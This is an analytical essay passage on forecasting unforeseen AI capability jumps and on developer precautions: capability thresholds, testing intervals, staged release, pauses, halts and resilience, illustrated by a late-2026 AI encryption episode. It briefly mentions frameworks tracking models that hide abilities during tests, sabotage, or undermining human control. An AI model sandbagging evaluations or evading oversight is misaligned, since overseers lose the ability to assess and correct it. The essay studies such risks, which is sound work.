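Forecasters often combine several models to avoid relying on one set of assumptions. Lifland and colleagues compared several methods in November. Extrapolating how well AI chooses experiments gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, while extrapolating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. A version of their main model that fits METR's finding gave February 2027. This is useful, but every method extends a trend in research that people already do, so adding more models of this kind would still cover only disagreement about speed.

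A mixture could cover more of the uncertainty if it included rival views about what lies beyond the human level. Take a forecaster who gives a 50% chance that transitions are impossible and a 50% chance that Laplace's formula applies. If the 10 past trials without a transition are relevant, the probability that transitions are impossible rises to 92%, and the chance of a transition in the next three trials is only about 2%. If trials below the human level are not evidence about trials above it, that probability stays at 50%, and the chance of a transition is 38%. Publishing only the average of these two forecasts would hide that the result depends most on whether the past trials are relevant.

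Another way is to put "something not on this list" among the options and give it a probability. Müller and Bostrom offered a similar option when they surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs, and respondents could choose more than one. Neural networks were chosen by 39.6% and "Other method(s) currently completely unknown" by 32.5%, ahead of robotics, logic and evolutionary algorithms. These are shares of respondents, not probabilities, but they show that experts will choose such an option when offered it.

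Scenarios such as *AI 2027* make people think through consequences that a probability leaves out. They describe new kinds of thought poorly because, as Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* observes, a writer has to be a genius to know what a genius in the story would do. Writing several scenarios doesn't solve this. CFG, a European think tank, began its set by identifying 25 parameters that could shape AI's development, but it could only include parameters it could name. A scenario can still include an event that people know only by its effects. For example, an AI might design batteries that work far better than any others, though no engineer can find out why.

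Finally, a forecaster can give a range of probabilities. "Between 12% and 40%, depending on where we start counting and whether GPT-4 was a transition" is more informative than 21%, because readers can see which assumption to argue about. A wide range may not settle any decision, but a single figure can be just as unhelpful. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty increases so quickly that even the median may be of little use to decision-makers. Forecasts would be most useful if they gave a range for each named milestone and a separate one for a change nobody has named, with the assumptions behind both.

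### Whether anyone can score "something else"

The usual objection to a catch-all option is that nobody can score it. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to something they can't describe, almost any surprise might count, so they could always claim to have been right.

The survey by Müller and Bostrom illustrates this problem. Today's leading models are neural networks, which were on the survey's list, but most use the transformer design, which did not exist in 2012. People who chose neural networks and people who chose a completely unknown method could both say they were right.

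One reply is that leaving the option out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so it doesn't avoid the problem. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, over many lists, something unlisted happens 20% of the time. A forecaster who always gives it 20% scores 0.16 on average, while one who always gives it 0% scores 0.20. To find out who did better, people only have to agree afterwards whether any of the listed options fits, without having described the missing events beforehand.

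Forecasters can make that agreement easier by naming a date, a panel of judges and a test. The test might require the panel to find a result that is demonstrably correct, that experts still can't explain after two years of trying, and that weaker AIs fail to reach even with a thousand times as long to think. Terms like these would have left much less room for argument than "completely unknown" did.

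The reply works for surprises in general, but forecasters who score well on ordinary lists might not do as well on transitions beyond the human level. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. Judges might also miss the event they were appointed to look for. If an AI had a thought that no person could recognise as important, the panel would rule that nothing had happened, and a forecaster who had called the event impossible would get the best score.

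## Precautions against transitions that cannot be described beforehand

A forecaster can give a probability to "something else", but an AI developer who takes that probability seriously also has to decide what to do about it. Most leading developers manage severe risks with *capability thresholds*. They name a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, test their models for it, and plan stronger safeguards for any model that has it. A model that gained a dangerous ability nobody had named could pass every test, and no threshold would require the developer to act.

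### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. One is for known chemical and biological weapons, and another is for novel ones. The third is for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out serious sabotage. The fourth is for AI that can automate research in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself.

None of the four covers cyberattacks, and this gap soon mattered. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in test scores. Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its cyber abilities, although the company's policy did not require this. The decision was sensible, but it depended on the judgement of the people in charge and concerned a danger that was already well known.

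For cases that the policy doesn't cover, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That lets Anthropic respond to an unforeseen ability but doesn't oblige anyone to look for one.

The research threshold comes closest to covering abilities that nobody has foreseen. A model can cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and still faster progress seems likely to follow. It doesn't matter which ability causes the speed-up, but the speed-up has to happen first, and people may disagree about whether it has. In November 2026, METR put the acceleration of AI research and development inside Anthropic at a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic judged that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed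 the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "tracked" categories for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also has "research" categories for dangers that OpenAI understands less well, such as models that hide their abilities during tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the research categories as a way to keep up with emerging capabilities, but someone still has to name each category. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability counts as a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that the danger is measurable. Nobody can measure an ability they can't describe, so this criterion excludes unforeseen abilities almost by definition.

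Even a danger identified in advance can arrive with little warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its framework, in its forthcoming model Astra. The evidence came from tests over the previous few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that when the company revised the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to this level.

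Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". By September 2025, these covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind said from the start that it expected to revise the framework as it learned more. Such revisions can address new dangers only after somebody has identified them.

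### Testing at fixed steps

Developers can decide in advance when to test a model, even if they don't know what changes to look for. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require a full round of tests whenever effective compute had risen fourfold or a model had received six months of improvements after its main training. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic's current policy drops the fourfold rule and requires a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

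The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × log(step) / log(growth per year)

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise would take about seven months. The table also gives the rise during a 30-day review.

| Growth per year | Time for a fourfold rise | Rise during a 30-day review |
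|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.2 months | 1.2 times |
| 22.5 times (if algorithms improve sixfold a year) | 5.3 months | 1.3 times |
| 100 times (double the pace in the first row) | 3.6 months | 1.5 times |

The last row uses Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, two years' worth of growth in one year. At that pace, a developer who tested every six months would see effective compute rise tenfold between tests.

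If a transition is equally likely at any point between two tests 7.2 months apart, it would go unnoticed for an average of 3.6 months. By then, the developer might have released the model to millions of people or used it to help train its successor. AI-assisted searches broke the record for the rank of an elliptic curve within a few days, so 3.6 months could be a long time.

These figures describe a smooth average, but developers build models in steps. If a new model uses ten times as much effective compute as the last one, its developer would have to test it partway through training to keep to fourfold increases. Abilities can also improve without new training, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did when its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 30 points with a different setup. This is a good reason for a time limit as well as a compute limit.

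One option is to use regular tests to measure how far a model's results differ from predictions. Before training a model, the developer could publish a predicted range for its score on each of several hundred tests, then stop and investigate if too many scores fell outside their ranges. Nobody would need to know in advance what the surprise would be. With 200 tests and ranges that should each hold 95% of the time, about ten scores would fall outside by chance, so the developer would have to look for more misses than that, or for much larger ones.

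This method would probably have flagged Mythos Preview. But people write the tests, so a model could gain a kind of thought that we lack and still score as expected on all of them.

### Safety margins, staged release and pauses

A safety margin allows for growth between tests. Anthropic's early policy called for tests that would give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability. At tenfold yearly growth, that increase takes 9.3 months, so a developer who tested every 7.2 months would have about two months to spare.

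Anthropic found it could not calculate the buffer with confidence, and in 2024 it dropped the requirement and relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said precise predictions might become necessary later. A margin therefore works best when progress is smooth and a transition is least likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly with scale.

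Developers can also add a margin of safety by blocking more requests than seems necessary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but for a service with a million sessions a day, that could still mean almost 50,000 interruptions. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Wider filters help with dangers close to the ones developers have already identified, but not with dangers in subjects that seem harmless, because nobody builds filters for those subjects.

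In a staged release, a small group uses a model before everyone else does. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a few cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and put Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, on general release. Early users may notice something alarming that the tests missed, but only if it happens in their sessions and they recognise it as alarming. Behaviour that occurs in one session out of 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 sessions, but a 95% chance of appearing in the first 30,000.

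A developer's staff usually have a model before outsiders do, so staged release may start too late. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. Its policy at the time required it to publish an analysis of some internal models within 30 days. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke this rule, since the analysis came out on 7 April, six weeks after staff got access.

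A pause between generations gives researchers time to study one model before the next one exists. A 30-day pause after each fourfold step would make a 7.2-month cycle about 14% longer. But hardware and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so the next step could be 4.8-fold instead of fourfold. OpenAI's sudden progress in 2026 may have come from two years of research it had been unable to use. A pause could therefore make a sudden jump more likely unless the developer also limits the size of the next step.

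### Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is to apply a threshold even when the danger is known. Anthropic has two biology thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

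Anthropic has judged each recent model to be below CB-2, but the company has not been very sure. It called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it expressed "some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having teams use it on two difficult research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

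Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what result would have put it above. He expects someone will eventually get around these failures of judgement and people will then notice a step change. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes.

His doubt is reasonable. If poor judgement is all that holds the model back, its feasibility scores could stay low through several generations and then rise quickly, just as a model can't finish a 50-step task until it can do the last missing step. The estimate of time saved nearly doubled, but nobody has shown how time saved relates to the ability to replace an expert. The improvement might also come from better tools that someone builds after the tests, since some of the teams' problems came from the software around the model and not necessarily from the model.

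More frequent tests would help, but such tests need dozens of skilled people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on them. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May.

### The precautionary principle

When a danger is serious but uncertain, people often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that if damage might be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A stronger version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe.

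AI companies already apply something like the stronger version to named dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But no test can rule out an ability that nobody has described, so if developers had to rule out such abilities before every release, they could never release anything.

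The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because delay is risky too. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI helped doctors prevent 1% of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 preventable deaths. Nobody can promise that benefit or describe the danger that delay is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues call a related problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

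The usual reply is that some mistakes can't be undone. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth giving up some benefit to avoid an irreversible step while there is more to learn. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 10 now, or 9 if the developer waits a year. There is a 5% chance that the model would cause an irreversible loss of 1,000, and a year of study would reveal whether it would.

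| Choice | Safe (95%) | Harmful (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −1,000 | −40.5 |
| Study for a year, then decide | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |

Waiting is much better than releasing the model now. If people could repair the harm and limit the loss to 10, releasing now would yield 9 on average, slightly more than waiting. With an irreversible loss of 1,000, releasing now is better only if the chance of harm is below about 0.1%. The forecast chance of a transition within three tenfold increases in effective compute ranged from 2% to 55%, depending on the assumptions, but a transition need not be harmful, and nobody knows how many would be.

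The strength of this reply depends on whether people learn anything by waiting. If the year of study revealed nothing, the developer would face the same risk for a smaller benefit. Researchers have found warning signs of some abilities in small models, which suggests that time for study has some value, but people could already name all of those abilities. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people die in the meantime and a less careful developer may take the lead.

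### Stopping, setting conditions or preparing

MIRI argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It believes that nobody can tell how close AI is to a dangerous threshold, and that people might not survive to correct their first serious mistake. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support for superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Its supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

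A great advantage of a halt is that nobody has to describe the danger. But governments have to decide where to stop, and the easiest thing to limit is the computing power that developers use in training. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit would allow 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would allow almost 8,000 times as much. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, though this restriction would be harder to enforce than a limit on computing power and would affect far more people.

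It is also unclear what would persuade scientists that superintelligence was safe. They would need an argument that holds for abilities nobody has thought of, because a system that had avoided every danger on a list might still pose others. Similarly, a strong containment building can protect people from several kinds of reactor accident, including some its designers never considered. Supporters of a halt could fairly say that they want a halt because no such argument exists for superintelligence.

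Others prefer conditional commitments, in which developers continue until a model reaches a specified level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such a commitment places little burden on developers if the danger never appears.

Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a company that paused alone for a year would find its rivals using ten times as much when it resumed. Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all of its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither commitment applies in a close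 race with careless competitors, which may be the most dangerous situation.

The conditions can also change. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to focus on whether AI can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. An AI might find a method so simple that a team no longer needed an expert, and it is debatable whether the new wording covers that. Mowshowitz also expects companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Such a revision is sensible if the crossing is in fact harmless, but it makes the threshold less useful against a danger that looks harmless at first.

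The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend preparing for harm while AI development continues. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They favour *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such attempts could concentrate power and create single points of failure.

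Building resilience takes less foresight than setting a threshold. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can cope with a cyberattack, a power cut or a faulty software update, whether or not anyone predicted it. But it can't cope with a year without computers, and no society can recover from a disaster that kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI will spread slowly. If a transition let AI systems act effectively without organisations first adopting them, people might have much less time to adapt.

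### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

An episode in late 2026 tested several of these precautions. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to them and kept their methods secret.

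Three days earlier, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had responded by calling for a faster move to *post-quantum* cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that relies on different mathematics. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also urged people to switch sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

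The warnings confused people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the NSA called for urgent action on the same day that it and two other government offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Officials knew what the danger was but kept it secret while asking people to act quickly. A warning about an ability that nobody understood would be at least as hard to explain.

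Testing before release worked well here because it gave defenders a head start. Thresholds helped less. Breaking codes was an obvious danger, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Staged release would have come too late, because the models made their discoveries before anyone outside the companies could use them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also used the episode to argue against slowing down. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks a slowdown in legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a pause by either one would probably have achieved little. But this reasoning applies only to a pause by one company. If every developer had stopped, as MIRI wants, the weaknesses might have stayed hidden longer, though a human mathematician could still have found them.

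The case for resilience is the strongest. Cryptographers developed the post-quantum standards to guard against quantum computers, and the standards turned out to protect against a discovery by AI too. That was partly luck. On 30 November, Anthropic had announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical, but a stronger attack of that kind would have left people with fewer alternatives.

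A more general precaution is *crypto-agility*, which means building systems so that their operators can quickly replace any encryption method that fails. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the episode has made agility the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one algorithm. Operators can prepare this way without knowing which method will fail, or whether a person, a quantum computer or an AI will break it.

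However, they have to prepare early. The NSA warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Someone who recorded a message in 2026 could read it in 2030 if a practical attack on its encryption appeared that year, even if the sender had switched to a safer method in 2027.
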